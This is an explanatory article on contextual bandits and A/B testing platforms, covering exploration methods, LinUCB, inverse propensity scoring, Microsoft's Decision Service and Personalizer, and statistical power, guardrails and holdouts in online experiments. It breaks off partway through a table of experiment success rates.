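# Contextual Bandits and A/B Testing Platforms as Simple Optimizing Systems

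## What contextual bandits and A/B tests are

A contextual bandit is learning software that picks one option for each visitor, records the visitor's response, and uses the record to pick better for later visitors. An A/B test is an experiment in which a company randomly splits its users into groups, gives each group a different version of its product, and compares a number such as revenue per user. A bandit can adjust itself from minute to minute, while an A/B test usually runs for a week or more before the company decides which version to keep. News sites, search engines, online shops and advertisers use both.

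Contextual bandits and A/B tests follow the same loop while a product is in normal use. They act on real users, observe what those users do, and update what later users get. They are about the simplest deployed systems that work this way.

### One visit to a news page

Suppose a reader opens the front page of a news site, where several articles could fill the top slot. The software gathers what it can about the request, such as the reader's location, which articles the same browser opened last week, and perhaps an age bracket. This information is the *context*. The software then chooses an article to show, and that choice is the *action* (much of the literature says "arm"). The site records a *reward* of 1 if the reader clicks and 0 otherwise. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) treated Yahoo's front page this way in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*. They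 point out that an article's expected reward is then exactly its click-through rate, the share of showings that end in a click. A system that maximizes total reward is therefore maximizing clicks, and it advances the publisher's other goals only so far as clicks reflect them.

A *policy* is a rule that maps each context to an action, for instance "sports for readers under 30, politics for everyone else". It can also map a context to probabilities of actions, such as showing sports nine times in ten. The site answers requests with one policy at a time, called the *served policy*, which does not itself learn. The site logs the context, action and reward of each visit, and a separate part of the system, the *learner*, uses the log to produce the next served policy. One click changes the policy very little, but after some thousands of visits, a reader who arrives in the evening may get a different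 article from the one a very similar reader got that morning.

The same loop also applies to settings without clicks. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes its use in data centers, where an operator must decide how long to wait before rebooting a machine that has stopped responding. The context is the machine's hardware and failure history, the action is a waiting time between one and nine minutes, and the reward is the negative of the total downtime.

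### Why the site has to explore

If a reader was shown the sports article, the log cannot contain what they would have done with the politics article in the same slot. Langford and Zhang, in *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*, build this into their definition of the problem. On each round, a context $x$ and a list of rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$, one for each possible action, are drawn together from a fixed probability distribution. The player sees $x$, picks one action $a$, and sees only its reward $r_a$, not the other $k-1$ rewards that were drawn.

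Agarwal and colleagues call this situation *partial feedback*. (Usage varies. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, calls it "bandit feedback" and keeps the other phrase for cases in between, such as a shop that sells a song at one price and can infer that the customer would also have bought it for less.)

Partial feedback is harmful mainly because clicks are rare, which makes early results noisy. Suppose young readers click a sports article 10% of the time and a politics article 4% of the time. A site that doesn't know this shows each article to twenty young readers, and from then on always shows them whichever has the higher average so far. The chance that sports gets no clicks from its twenty readers is $0.9^{20}$, about 12%, and the chance that politics gets at least one is about 56%. Both happen in roughly one launch out of fifteen. The site then shows young readers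 politics permanently, because the average for sports is zero and the average for politics can never fall back to zero. More traffic doesn't help, because all of the new data is about politics.

The remedy is *exploration*, which means deliberately choosing actions that don't currently look best in order to learn about them. Slivkins asks of an algorithm that always picks the first arm, "how would it know if arm 2 is better?" Once the site has good estimates, exploring by showing politics to a young reader loses it 0.06 clicks on average. The site still has to keep exploring because, as Agarwal and colleagues note, a group's preferences may change. Skipping exploration tends to go badly. According to *The Multiworld Testing Decision Service*, a blog post that announced a Microsoft tool for contextual bandits, many people have built online learning systems that ignore how the system's own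 choices bias its data, and those systems "fail near-universally". They can become good at predicting which articles the site showed, and readers therefore clicked, without being good at finding the articles it should have shown.

Bandits differ from supervised learning, the standard way to train a program from labeled examples, because they receive only partial feedback. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts photos into dogs and cats. Once the program has a photo's true label, it can check every answer it could have given, including those it did not give. A news site could do the same only if each reader reported which of the available articles they would have clicked. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), a dissertation, likewise treats this limited feedback as the fundamental difference between the two problems, and as the source of the tension between exploring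 and using what the system has already learned.

In another respect a contextual bandit is easier than it might be. Reinforcement learning, the study of how software can learn from rewards by trial and error, mostly deals with actions that change the situation in which the next action takes place. A chess move changes the board. In a contextual bandit the next context does not depend on the last action. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, writes this as

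$$p(w_t \mid w_{t-1}, a_t) = p(w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is the context at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. In words, the odds of each kind of visitor turning up are the same whatever the site has just shown. The action still affects the reward, but it affects nothing beyond it. This removes what researchers call the credit assignment problem, the work of deciding which of many earlier actions deserves the credit or blame for a later result. With that gone, the blog post says, software can solve contextual bandits in the same general manner as ordinary supervised problems, whereas standard reinforcement learning algorithms fail badly on some quite natural tasks.

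The assumption that contexts are independent may not hold for readers. Someone who sees sports at the top of the page every morning for a year may click differently by the end of it. A learner built on this assumption credits each action only with the reward from that visit, whether or not the assumption holds.

### What an A/B test adds

*Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) describes the simplest experiment as a comparison between a control, normally the existing version, and a treatment, the version with the change. The software randomly assigns each user to one of the two and keeps the assignment, so returning users see the same version. It logs what users do. At the end, analysts compare the two groups' averages on the *decision metric*, a number the company chose beforehand.

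In 2012 a Microsoft employee suggested lengthening the title line of ads on Bing, the company's search engine. Nobody thought much of the idea, and it sat in a backlog for more than six months until a developer coded it and showed it to a random share of users. Within hours an alarm went off because revenue was too high, which usually means a bug, but the increase was real. The change raised Bing's revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significantly hurting the main measures of user experience. *Introduction and Motivation* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) recounts this story to argue that people are bad at judging ideas in advance. Failed ideas are also evidence of this, since only a third of the ideas that Microsoft teams tested on the company's platform improved the metric they were meant to improve.

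Random assignment matters because a correlation in ordinary usage data may not reflect cause and effect. Users of Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel their subscriptions, because heavy users run into more of these problems and are also less likely to leave. Randomly assigned groups don't differ systematically in how heavily they use the product, or in anything else except the change being tested. If the metric differs between the groups by more than chance would produce, the change very probably caused the difference.

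An A/B test also gives only partial feedback, because each user sees one version and nobody learns what the same user would have done with the other. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so the company can still compare the versions. An A/B test is a form of exploration (a common one, according to Agarwal and colleagues) that the company runs for a fixed period.

### Two articles and two groups of readers

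A small invented example shows the difference between the two methods. A news site has two articles for its top slot, one on sports and one on politics. Half of its readers are young and half are older. Young readers click sports 10% of the time and politics 4%, while older readers click sports 5% and politics 8%. There are four policies that assign one article to each group.

| Policy | Young readers | Older readers | All readers |
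|---|---|---|---|
| Sports for everyone | 10% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Politics for everyone | 4% | 8% | 6% |
| Sports for the young, politics for the older | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| Politics for the young, sports for the older | 4% | 5% | 4.5% |

An A/B test that shows some readers one article and the rest the other, regardless of age, compares the first two rows. With enough readers, it finds click rates of 7.5% for sports and 6% for the other article, so the site puts sports at the top for everyone. Sports is the better choice if everyone must see the same article, but the older half of the audience prefers the other one, and showing them sports loses three clicks per hundred older readers. A policy that uses the context reaches 9%, or 900 clicks per 10,000 visits, compared with 750 when everyone sees sports.

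A company could find the 9% with an A/B test, but somebody would have to think of breaking the result down by age, or of building the third policy and running it against the first. With twenty groups of readers and ten articles, there are $10^{20}$ policies of this kind, too many for a team to write out and test one at a time. In a contextual bandit, the learner searches the possible policies using the log.

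The bandit can only use differences that appear in its context, so a site that has no information about a reader's age, and nothing correlated with age, cannot get a click rate above 7.5%. Exploration also lowers the overall click rate, to about 8.8% if the site fills the slot at random on one visit in ten and follows the best policy on the rest.

### Where the two practices came from

Bandit problems began in medicine in 1933, when William Thompson studied clinical trials that keep giving patients the worse of two treatments after the evidence has begun to favor the other. The name came later, from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits," that look alike but pay differently. Slivkins traces their use on the web to 2007, when Langford and Zhang wrote about matching ads to web pages. A/B tests descend from the field experiments that the statistician Ronald Fisher ran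 at an English agricultural station in the 1920s. They moved online with the internet businesses of the late 1990s. The rise of these businesses gave companies an unprecedented chance to base decisions on large amounts of data, according to *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2022). Google's engineers ran their first A/B test in 2000 to decide how many search results a page should show, according to The Conversation's *A/B testing*. Large internet companies now run thousands to tens of thousands of these tests a year.

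### Agency and the measured target

In the example, a bandit would learn to show sports to younger readers and politics to older ones without anyone having written that rule. It would do so by trying different choices on readers and keeping those that raised a number, much like an agent pursuing a goal. However, the served policy is a fixed rule between updates, the learner only processes a log, and people decided that a click counts as 1. It is unclear which of these parts, if any, should be called an optimizer, and whether the loop has any incentive to change readers' tastes rather than cater to their existing ones.

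The metric that a bandit or A/B test optimizes can differ from what its owners want. Slivkins, listing applications of bandits, gives the reward for web search as 1 if the user is satisfied. A server can't log satisfaction, so it logs something like a click or a return visit, and the company has to hope that this number keeps tracking satisfaction even after the system starts selecting for it. According to Goodhart's law, such measures tend to stop working once they are optimized, which both bandits and A/B tests do by design.

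## How a contextual bandit learns while it serves users

Contextual bandit algorithms differ mainly in how they explore. The simplest explore at random, while others focus on the articles whose click rates are most uncertain.

### Exploring at random

*Epsilon-greedy* sets aside a fixed share of visits, $\epsilon$, for exploration. On those visits the software picks an article at random, with equal odds for each. On the rest it shows the article with the highest estimated click rate for that kind of reader.

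The cost is easy to work out for the site with two articles. Once the learner has found the best policy (sports for young readers, politics for older ones), that policy gets a click rate of 9%. A random article gets 7% from young readers and 6.5% from older ones, or 6.75% overall. With $\epsilon = 20\%$ the site gets

$$0.8 \times 9\% + 0.2 \times 6.75\% = 8.55\%,$$

which is 45 fewer clicks per 10,000 visits than the best policy would get without exploration.

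In return, the site recovers from an unlucky start. Suppose again that none of the first twenty young readers clicks sports, and the site switches them all to politics. Under epsilon-greedy, one young reader in ten still sees sports. After a thousand more young readers, the site has shown sports about a hundred more times and received ten clicks. The average for sports is then around 8%, well above the 4% for politics, so the site switches back.

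This loss continues for as long as $\epsilon$ stays at 20%. Li and colleagues note that if $\epsilon$ shrinks at a suitable rate, the average loss per visit falls to zero, because the software keeps trying every article, but less and less often. That works well when click rates are stable. On a news site, however, the articles change by the hour, so the software always has something new to explore.

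Epsilon-greedy also explores blindly. An article that 10,000 readers have ignored gets as many random showings as one that went up a minute ago.

### Exploring where the estimate is uncertain

Algorithms based on an *upper confidence bound* treat those two articles differently. They estimate each article's click rate, add its margin of error, and show the article with the highest sum. An article can be shown because its estimate is high or because its margin is wide. If an article with a wide margin is poor, showing it more narrows the margin until the algorithm stops choosing it.

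LinUCB, the algorithm that Li and colleagues proposed for Yahoo's front page, does this with context. It describes the reader by a list of $d$ numbers, the feature vector $x$, and assumes that the expected reward of article $a$ is a weighted sum of those numbers, $x^\top \theta_a$. The weights $\theta_a$ are unknown, and each article has its own. For each article the learner keeps a $d \times d$ matrix $A_a$, which summarizes the readers who have seen the article, and a vector $b_a$, which summarizes the readers who clicked. $A_a$ starts as the identity matrix and $b_a$ as zeros. On each visit the algorithm does the following:

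1. It estimates every article's weights as $\hat\theta_a = A_a^{-1} b_a$. This is *ridge regression*, ordinary least-squares fitting with a penalty on large weights, which keeps the estimates close to zero while there is little data.
2. It computes a confidence bonus for every article, $\alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}$. The bonus is large when few readers with similar features have seen the article, and $\alpha$ is a number that the engineers choose.
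3. It shows the article with the highest value of $x^\top\hat\theta_a + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}$.
4. It observes the reward $r$ and updates the records of the article it showed: $A_a$ becomes $A_a + x x^\top$, and $b_a$ becomes $b_a + r x$. The other articles' records stay as they were.

For the two-article site, let the first feature be 1 for young readers and 0 for older ones, and the second the reverse. The formulas then reduce to counting. If $n$ young readers have seen an article, the estimate for young readers is their clicks divided by $n+1$, and the bonus is $\alpha/\sqrt{n+1}$. Say that 99 young readers have seen sports and 10 of them clicked, while 24 have seen politics and 1 clicked. With $\alpha = 1$, the sums are these:

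| Article | Estimate | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Politics | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The bandit shows the next young reader politics, although sports has the better record so far. If that reader and the nine after them don't click, the sum for politics drops just below 0.20 and the bandit switches to sports.

A larger $\alpha$ means more exploration. Li and colleagues derive a value that, with high probability, makes the bonus at least as large as the error in the estimated click rate. They warn that this value may be too cautious in practice, and they tuned $\alpha$ on data instead. Clicks fell when $\alpha$ was too small, because the algorithm failed to discover good articles, and also when it was too large, because the algorithm wasted visits on bad ones.

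LinUCB is deterministic, so it always shows the same article given the same records and reader. This makes its logs less useful for judging other policies.

### The Yahoo! test

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on recorded visits to Yahoo!'s front page. In May 2009, Yahoo! had shown randomly chosen articles during a random sample of visits, and the researchers replayed one week of these visits, which contained more than 33 million events.

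The replay goes through the recorded visits in order and works out which article the algorithm would have shown on each. If the visitor saw that article, the visit counts, and the algorithm learns from whether the visitor clicked. Otherwise, the replay skips the visit. With ten articles, it skips about nine visits in ten. The visits it keeps are still a fair sample, because each visitor saw a randomly chosen article. Li and colleagues prove that the result matches a live run on average if the visits are independent of one another. A replay therefore can't capture any effect that an article has on the same reader's later visits.

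LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a version of epsilon-greedy that ignored context. This figure is for what Li and colleagues call the deployment bucket, the readers who simply get the article with the best current estimate. A separate learning bucket holds the readers on whom the algorithm explores. Splitting the results by bucket and by algorithm shows where the gain came from:

| Algorithm | Deployment bucket | Learning bucket |
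|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, no context | baseline | baseline |
| Confidence bonus, no context | 0% | +18.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy with context | +10.8% | −1.2% |
| LinUCB (confidence bonus with context) | +12.5% | +24.2% |

Most of the 12.5% gain came from using context, since epsilon-greedy with the same linear model gained 10.8%. Without context, even a rule that knew in hindsight which articles were the most popular overall beat the baseline by only about 1%. The confidence bonus mainly helped readers in the learning bucket, who saw fewer bad articles.

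The bonus mattered more when data was scarce. When the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the log, epsilon-greedy with context still beat the baseline by 2.3% in the deployment bucket, while LinUCB beat it by 12%. A hybrid version of LinUCB beat it by 20.1%. In the hybrid, articles share some weights, so a click on one article also informs the estimates for others.

### Judging a policy that never ran

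The replay needs a log in which every article had equal odds, and few sites want to collect much data that way. *Inverse propensity scoring* works with less even odds, as long as the software chose with some randomness and recorded the probabilities. The probability with which the system chose the action it took is the action's *propensity*. Agarwal and colleagues log four things for each visit: the context $x$, the action $a$, the reward $r$ and the propensity $p$. From $N$ such visits they estimate the average reward of any policy $\pi$ as

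$$\text{ips}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_t) = a_t\}\, r_t}{p_t}.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{\dots\}$ equals 1 when $\pi$ would have chosen the action that the system took, and 0 otherwise. So the formula uses only the rewards from visits where the two actions match, and divides each reward by that visit's propensity.

Suppose the news site shows sports to everyone by default and fills the slot at random on 20% of visits. A reader then sees sports with probability 0.9 and politics with probability 0.1. The site wants to know how well it would do with sports for the young and politics for older readers, a policy it has never run. Here are five visits from the log:

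| Reader | Article shown | Propensity | Click | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Sports | 0.9 | yes | 1/0.9 = 1.11 |
| Older | Sports | 0.9 | yes | 0 (policies disagree) |
| Older | Politics | 0.1 | yes | 1/0.1 = 10 |
| Young | Politics | 0.1 | no | 0 (policies disagree) |
| Young | Sports | 0.9 | no | 0 (no click) |

The contributions add up to 11.11, and dividing by five visits gives an estimate of 2.2 clicks per visit. The true rate can't be that high, because a visit produces at most one click. If the one older reader who saw politics hadn't clicked, the estimate would have been 0.22. The method is correct on average, but a single click with a propensity of 0.1 counts as ten, so estimates from a short log vary widely.

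It settles down with more data. Take 2,000 visits, half from young readers, with clicks at exactly the average rates. Of the 1,000 young readers, 900 see sports and 90 of them click. Of the 1,000 older readers, 100 see politics and 8 click. The estimate is

$$\frac{90/0.9 + 8/0.1}{2000} = \frac{100 + 80}{2000} = 9\%,$$

which is the true rate for that policy. Dividing by the propensity works because an older reader had one chance in ten of seeing politics, so each one who saw it stands in for ten. The same 2,000 visits also give the right figures for the other three policies: 7.5% for sports for everyone, 6% for politics for everyone, and 4.5% for the reversed assignment. An A/B test would have needed a separate group of readers for each.

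This method fails on data collected by LinUCB on its own. LinUCB shows its chosen article with probability 1 and every other article with probability 0, so its log contains no visits for evaluating a policy that would choose a different article for the same kind of reader.

### A billion policies for the price of 21 tests

Reusing one log becomes more valuable as the number of policies grows. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability $1-\delta$ the estimates for all $K$ policies are simultaneously within about

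$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{p_{\min} N}\log\frac{K}{\delta}}$$

of the truth, according to Agarwal and colleagues. Here $C$ is a small constant and $p_{\min}$ is the lowest probability that the system ever gives to an action. The number of policies enters the error only through its logarithm.

Large errors become exponentially rarer as data accumulates. If some number of extra visits halves the chance that one policy's estimate misses by more than a given margin, then roughly the same number of visits halves it again. With $K$ policies, the chance that at least one estimate misses by that much is at most $K$ times the chance for a single policy. Doubling the number of policies therefore requires only enough extra visits for one more halving. An A/B test, by contrast, assigns separate readers to each policy, so doubling the number of policies doubles the traffic required.

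For 95% confidence, $\log(K/\delta)$ is about 3.0 for a single policy and 23.7 for a billion, so evaluating a billion policies takes about eight times as many visits as evaluating one. Evaluating all $10^{20}$ ways of assigning ten articles to twenty groups of readers takes about sixteen times as many. The learner can avoid scoring every policy individually by turning the logged data into a standard classification problem, in which some errors are penalized more heavily than others. Existing software then searches for a good policy of a given form, such as a linear model or a decision tree.

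Agarwal and colleagues sum up the gain as evaluating a billion policies with the data needed for 21 A/B tests. The 21 is evidently the natural logarithm of a billion, which is 20.7. It indicates how the data requirement grows with the number of policies, but not how much traffic a site needs, because it leaves out $p_{\min}$. If a site explores on 33% of visits and has thirty articles, an article that isn't the current favorite has a propensity of only about 1%, and each click on it counts about ninety times. The policies must also choose among actions the site has already tried on some visitors. For example, the log has no data on how people would respond to a checkout page that nobody has seen.

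### The Decision Service

Agarwal and colleagues built these methods into the Decision Service, a general-purpose system from Microsoft that other teams could attach to their products. It repeats four steps: explore, log, learn and deploy. The researchers found that existing systems mostly handled learning and deployment, and neglected exploration and logging, the steps that produce the data. The service's largest user was MSN, Microsoft's news site, which had tens of millions of readers and received thousands of requests per second.

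When a reader opens the MSN home page, the *explore* step runs on MSN's web servers. Editors have already chosen and ranked the available articles, typically a few dozen. For a logged-in reader, the context includes age, location and the topics of stories they have clicked before. For anyone else, it is only the location. The service uses epsilon-greedy with $\epsilon = 33\%$, so on a third of its decisions it picks at random from the editors' list. It learns from clicks on the most prominent slot and uses the resulting policy to fill the other slots too. Editors can still lock an article in place, for example during breaking news. A decision takes about 0.2 milliseconds on average. The service seeds its random number generator with the visit's identification number, so engineers can later reproduce any decision exactly.

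The *log* step records the context, the action and the propensity at the moment of the decision, which avoids several common data-collection errors. The reward arrives later and separately, because a click comes from the reader's browser. On MSN, the service waits ten minutes and sets the reward to 1 if the reader clicks within that time and 0 otherwise. The wait is the same for every article, because otherwise articles that attract fast clicks, such as clickbait in Agarwal and colleagues' example, would temporarily look better than they are.

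The *learn* step processes the completed records one at a time, slightly adjusting the weights of a linear model after each. Many such algorithms reduce the size of these adjustments, called the *learning rate*, as they process more data. This is sensible if readers and articles stay the same, but on a news site it would leave the model fitted too closely to last week's stories. The service therefore resets the learning rate every day on MSN, while Complex, a media site with far less traffic, used a constant rate. The learner can also use inverse propensity scoring to keep running estimates of how other policies would perform, including the editors' own ranking. A company could use these estimates to return to a safe policy automatically if the learned one performed worse.

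In the *deploy* step, the service stores the new model, and MSN's servers fetch the latest version every five minutes. A reader's click at nine o'clock can therefore start to affect what other readers see between about 9:10 and 9:15. In a test with waiting times cut to a minimum, a new event changed the served policy after about seven seconds.

In a replay of a day of MSN data, the learned policy passed the editors' ranking after 65,000 interactions, or about a minute of traffic at a thousand requests per second. By the end of the day, it was 42% ahead.

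Engineers could also use the stored logs to improve the learner. For Complex, they began with epsilon-greedy, then tested alternatives on the data it had collected. They found a better exploration method, a different learning rate and a better set of features without running another live experiment.

### What the service gained

MSN decided whether to adopt the Decision Service by running an A/B test. The control was the editors' ranking, which had beaten earlier attempts at machine learning. Over two weeks, the service raised the click rate by more than 25% on the Slate, one segment of the home page. On the Panel, a segment with ten times the traffic, the increase was 5.3%. Agarwal and colleagues consider the Panel result more significant. If readers clicked at similar rates in both places, the Panel gained about twice as many extra clicks as the Slate. Measures of longer-term engagement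 held steady or improved, and MSN made the service the default for logged-in readers in early 2016.

The reported improvements differ across accounts. The abstract of the Decision Service paper reports improvements of 25–30% for two content sites, while its introduction gives 14–25% for the live deployments. Agarwal and Langford, announcing a public version in 2017, wrote that clicks on MSN rose 26%. Microsoft later listed average gains of 26% at MSN and 30% at Complex. None of these figures reflects the 5.3% on the Panel, so a reader who relies on them would expect too large a gain on a busy part of a page.

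These gains are also relative to human editors, so it is hard to know how much came from context. The comparison is cleaner for a third customer, TrackRevenue, which used the service to choose landing pages for advertisements inside apps, because its previous system was an epsilon-greedy bandit without context. Revenue rose by 18%, which is of the same order as the 12.5% at Yahoo.

When Microsoft's cloud business considered the service for unresponsive machines, its existing rule was always to wait ten minutes before giving up on a machine. Its records therefore showed what would have happened after any shorter wait, which made the feedback unusually close to complete. From these records, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a learned policy would cut wasted time by 19%. Once such a policy goes live and gives up on a machine early, the company no longer learns whether that machine would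 have recovered a few minutes later, so the feedback becomes partial.

### How quickly a frozen policy goes stale

The loop between learner and served policy matters partly because a trained policy can become outdated. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with three days of MSN data. They trained a policy on the first day's data, then stopped updating it and compared it each later day with a policy trained on that day's data. The old policy got 73% of the new policy's click rate on the second day and 46% on the third.

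A loss of that size is greater than the learned policy's advantage over the editors. On its best day in the A/B test, MSN's learned policy had a click rate 55% higher than the editors' ranking. A policy with 46% of that click rate would be almost 30% below the editors' ranking. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different months, but it suggests that a frozen policy would do worse than the editors within two days. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the decline to new articles and to news events that shift readers' interests.

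To be useful, a bandit on a news site must keep learning for as long as the site runs, and keep exploring so that it has fresh data to learn from. Many other machine-learning systems are trained once and then run unchanged for months.

### From research project to retired product

MSN first tried the Decision Service in September 2015, according to Microsoft, and a public preview called Custom Decision Service followed in May 2017. The company then turned the project into a commercial product, Azure Personalizer, according to Microsoft's *Real World Reinforcement Learning*.

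Personalizer reduced the loop to two calls from the customer's software. In the "Rank" call, the software sent the context and the possible actions and got back the action to take. In the "Reward" call, it reported how well that action had worked. Microsoft's *Configure Personalizer learning loop* describes the settings. Customers chose how long to wait for a reward, what to record if none arrived (normally 0), and what percentage of calls to use for exploration. They could update the model every minute, every 15 minutes or every hour. Microsoft suggested 15 minutes for live news and considered a slower schedule effective for most other uses. If a customer changed the reward settings or the exploration rate, the service discarded the current model and trained a new one on the last two days of data.

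A setting called Apprentice mode let a company try the service without risk. The model learned from the existing system's choices and their results, while every Rank call returned the choice that system would have made.

Microsoft stopped letting customers create new Personalizer resources on September 20, 2023. Microsoft's *Ending Support in 2026* lists the service's retirement date as October 1, 2026. Microsoft advised customers to move to learning-loop, an open-source version they could run themselves.

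### Contextual bandits in 2025 and 2026

Dream11, a fantasy-sports platform, used a contextual bandit to choose which contests to offer each user. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) describes a test on 6 million users in February and March 2025, in which the bandit refreshed each user's list of contests at fixed intervals. Its reward combined revenue, weighted 1.0, with short-term engagement and long-term retention, each weighted 0.5.

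The American retailer Target uses LinUCB in nearly its 2010 form. *Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) describes the rows of recommendations on Target's product pages, such as "Users also Viewed." The algorithm scores 18 possible rows and shows the seven with the highest sums of estimate and bonus, ordered from highest to lowest. The context has 24 features, including the product's category, its price, whether it is on sale and what the visitor has looked at in the past two weeks. A click on a row gives a reward of 1. Rows near the top get more clicks simply because more people see them, so the learner can correct for this by scaling up the rewards from lower positions. Target retrains the model once a day.

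A live A/B test of almost two weeks compared the bandit with a fixed order of rows that was the same for every product. The bandit raised the click rate by 4.9% on the website and 2.4% in the app. It was rewarded only for clicks, but the share of sessions that led to an order also rose, by 2.8% on the website and 0.23% in the app. In the first few days the algorithm spread its choices widely, then it favored a few rows, depending on the product. On a page for a discounted item, for example, it gave a prominent place to a row of similar items on sale.

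Rath and colleagues relied on a live test because they consider offline comparison of bandit algorithms inherently infeasible. That claim is too strong in general, since the Yahoo! replay and inverse propensity scoring both allow such comparisons. It holds for logs from a fixed ordering or from LinUCB alone, because neither contains deliberate randomness.

Another recent deployment avoids the problem by combining the two kinds of exploration. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a bandit that chooses among five push notifications. LinUCB makes most of the choices, but the system makes 10% of them uniformly at random. The researchers then used the random choices to test how other definitions of the reward would have performed.

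## How an A/B testing platform decides what to keep

A company runs an A/B test to answer one question, such as whether longer ad titles bring in more revenue. An *experimentation platform* is the software, metrics and decision rules it uses to run many such tests. In 2017, the travel site Booking.com had more than a thousand tests running at once. According to *Democratizing online controlled experiments at Booking.com* (2017), the company left every step to its departments, from proposing a change to analyzing the results and making the decision.

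Each test goes through the same cycle:

1. Somebody proposes a change to the product and builds it.
2. An A/B test compares the changed version with the current one on the decision metric and several other metrics.
3. The company ships the change to everyone or drops it.
4. The next proposal starts from the product as it now stands.

When a change ships, the treatment in one test becomes the control in the next. A long series of tests can therefore take a product far from where it started, although each test compares only neighboring versions. A thousand tests can share the same users because the software splits users at random separately for each test, so the other tests affect both of its groups about equally.

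### When a difference counts

Suppose the news site shows sports to everyone and gets clicks on 7.5% of visits. An editor believes larger headlines would raise this to 7.7%. Even if headline size has no effect, two random groups of readers will rarely click at exactly the same rate, so the site needs a rule for deciding when to attribute a difference to the headlines.

The rule compares the difference between the two groups' averages with its *standard error*, the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. If each group has $n$ readers and the metric has standard deviation $\sigma$ from one reader to the next, then

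$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

A reward of 0 or 1 with average $p$ has variance $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$, so $\sigma$ is about 0.26 at a click rate of 7.5%. With 10,000 readers in each group, the standard error is 0.37 percentage points, nearly twice the improvement the editor hopes for.

By convention, a difference is *statistically significant* if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. When a change has no effect, chance produces a difference that large in 5% of tests, and in half of those the new version looks better. This 5% is the *significance threshold*. The *power* of a test is its probability of giving a significant result when the change has an effect of a given size. With 10,000 readers per group, the site would have about an 8% chance of detecting the editor's improvement.

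Most companies aim for 80% power. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, show how this determines the number of users. A measured difference falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one only 20% of the time. For 80% power, the true difference $\delta$ must therefore lie 0.84 standard errors above the 1.96 needed for significance:

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

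For a rise from 7.5% to 7.7%,

$$n \approx \frac{16 \times 0.075 \times 0.925}{0.002^2} = 277{,}500.$$

The site needs 277,500 readers in each group, or 555,000 in total. Because the formula squares $\delta$, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many readers. Detecting the 1.5-point gap between sports for everyone and politics for everyone takes only about 4,900 readers per group.

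A rise from 7.5% to 7.7% is a relative gain of 2.7%, which would be a very good result for a large site. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that typical effects are below 1% and rarely exceed 2% or 3%. The average successful test by Airbnb's search team raised the share of visitors who book by 0.3%. The news site would need about 22 million readers in each group to detect a relative gain of 0.3% in clicks.

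### Decision metrics, guardrails and holdouts

Companies mostly care about results that take longer to appear than a test can last, such as the number of daily users in six months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. Typical tests at these companies last three days to three months. The decision metric, also called the overall evaluation criterion, is therefore often a short-term measure that the company expects to predict the long-term one. A company that wants more daily users in six months might look at clicks, comments and return visits over seven days.

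The experts found it hard to do better than the simplest choice, measuring the long-term metric itself over a short period. A review of 200 tests at Netflix supports this, since the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. But two months is still too short to rule out effects that build up over a year.

A *guardrail metric* is one that a change must not make worse, even if the decision metric improves. Load times and crash rates are common examples. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* counts a change as a win if at least one success metric improves significantly and no metric, including the guardrails, gets significantly worse. Spotify makes guardrails compulsory because small losses add up. It gives the example of a 0.2% drop in a metric that nobody was watching. Fifty such drops would lower the metric by almost 10%.

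A guardrail works only if the test has enough users to detect the harm. In a small test, a metric that gets worse by 0.2% will usually look unchanged. Spotify therefore treats a finding of no effect as usable only if the test had enough statistical power on every metric.

A *holdout* is a group of users from whom the company withholds a change, or all of a team's changes, for months after everyone else has them. Comparing the holdout with other users shows the long-term effect. Sigerson and colleagues cite a test of notification badges at Pinterest that ran for more than a year. The badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but the gain later fell to 2.5%. The decision to keep them was right, but the early figure overstated their long-term effect. Companies tend to reserve holdouts for their most important changes, because engineers have to maintain an old version of the product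 and the users who have it miss out on improvements.

### How many ideas succeed

Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tests a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues. They cite published figures of more than 25,000 a year for Booking.com, about 100,000 for Microsoft and "hundreds of thousands" for Meta. Chatbot makers can use the same method to test a change to a language model or to its standing instructions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in September 2025 that it was buying Statsig, which sells an experimentation platform. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI Buys Statsig for $1.1B* that OpenAI agreed to pay entirely in stock. OpenAI said in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* that it already relied on Statsig's platform to release features, and that owning it would speed up experiments across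 its products.

Most of the ideas that companies test don't improve the decision metric. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer collected published success rates and worked out what they imply about the reliability of a significant win:

| Company or team | Ideas that succeed | Significant wins that are false |
|---|---|---|
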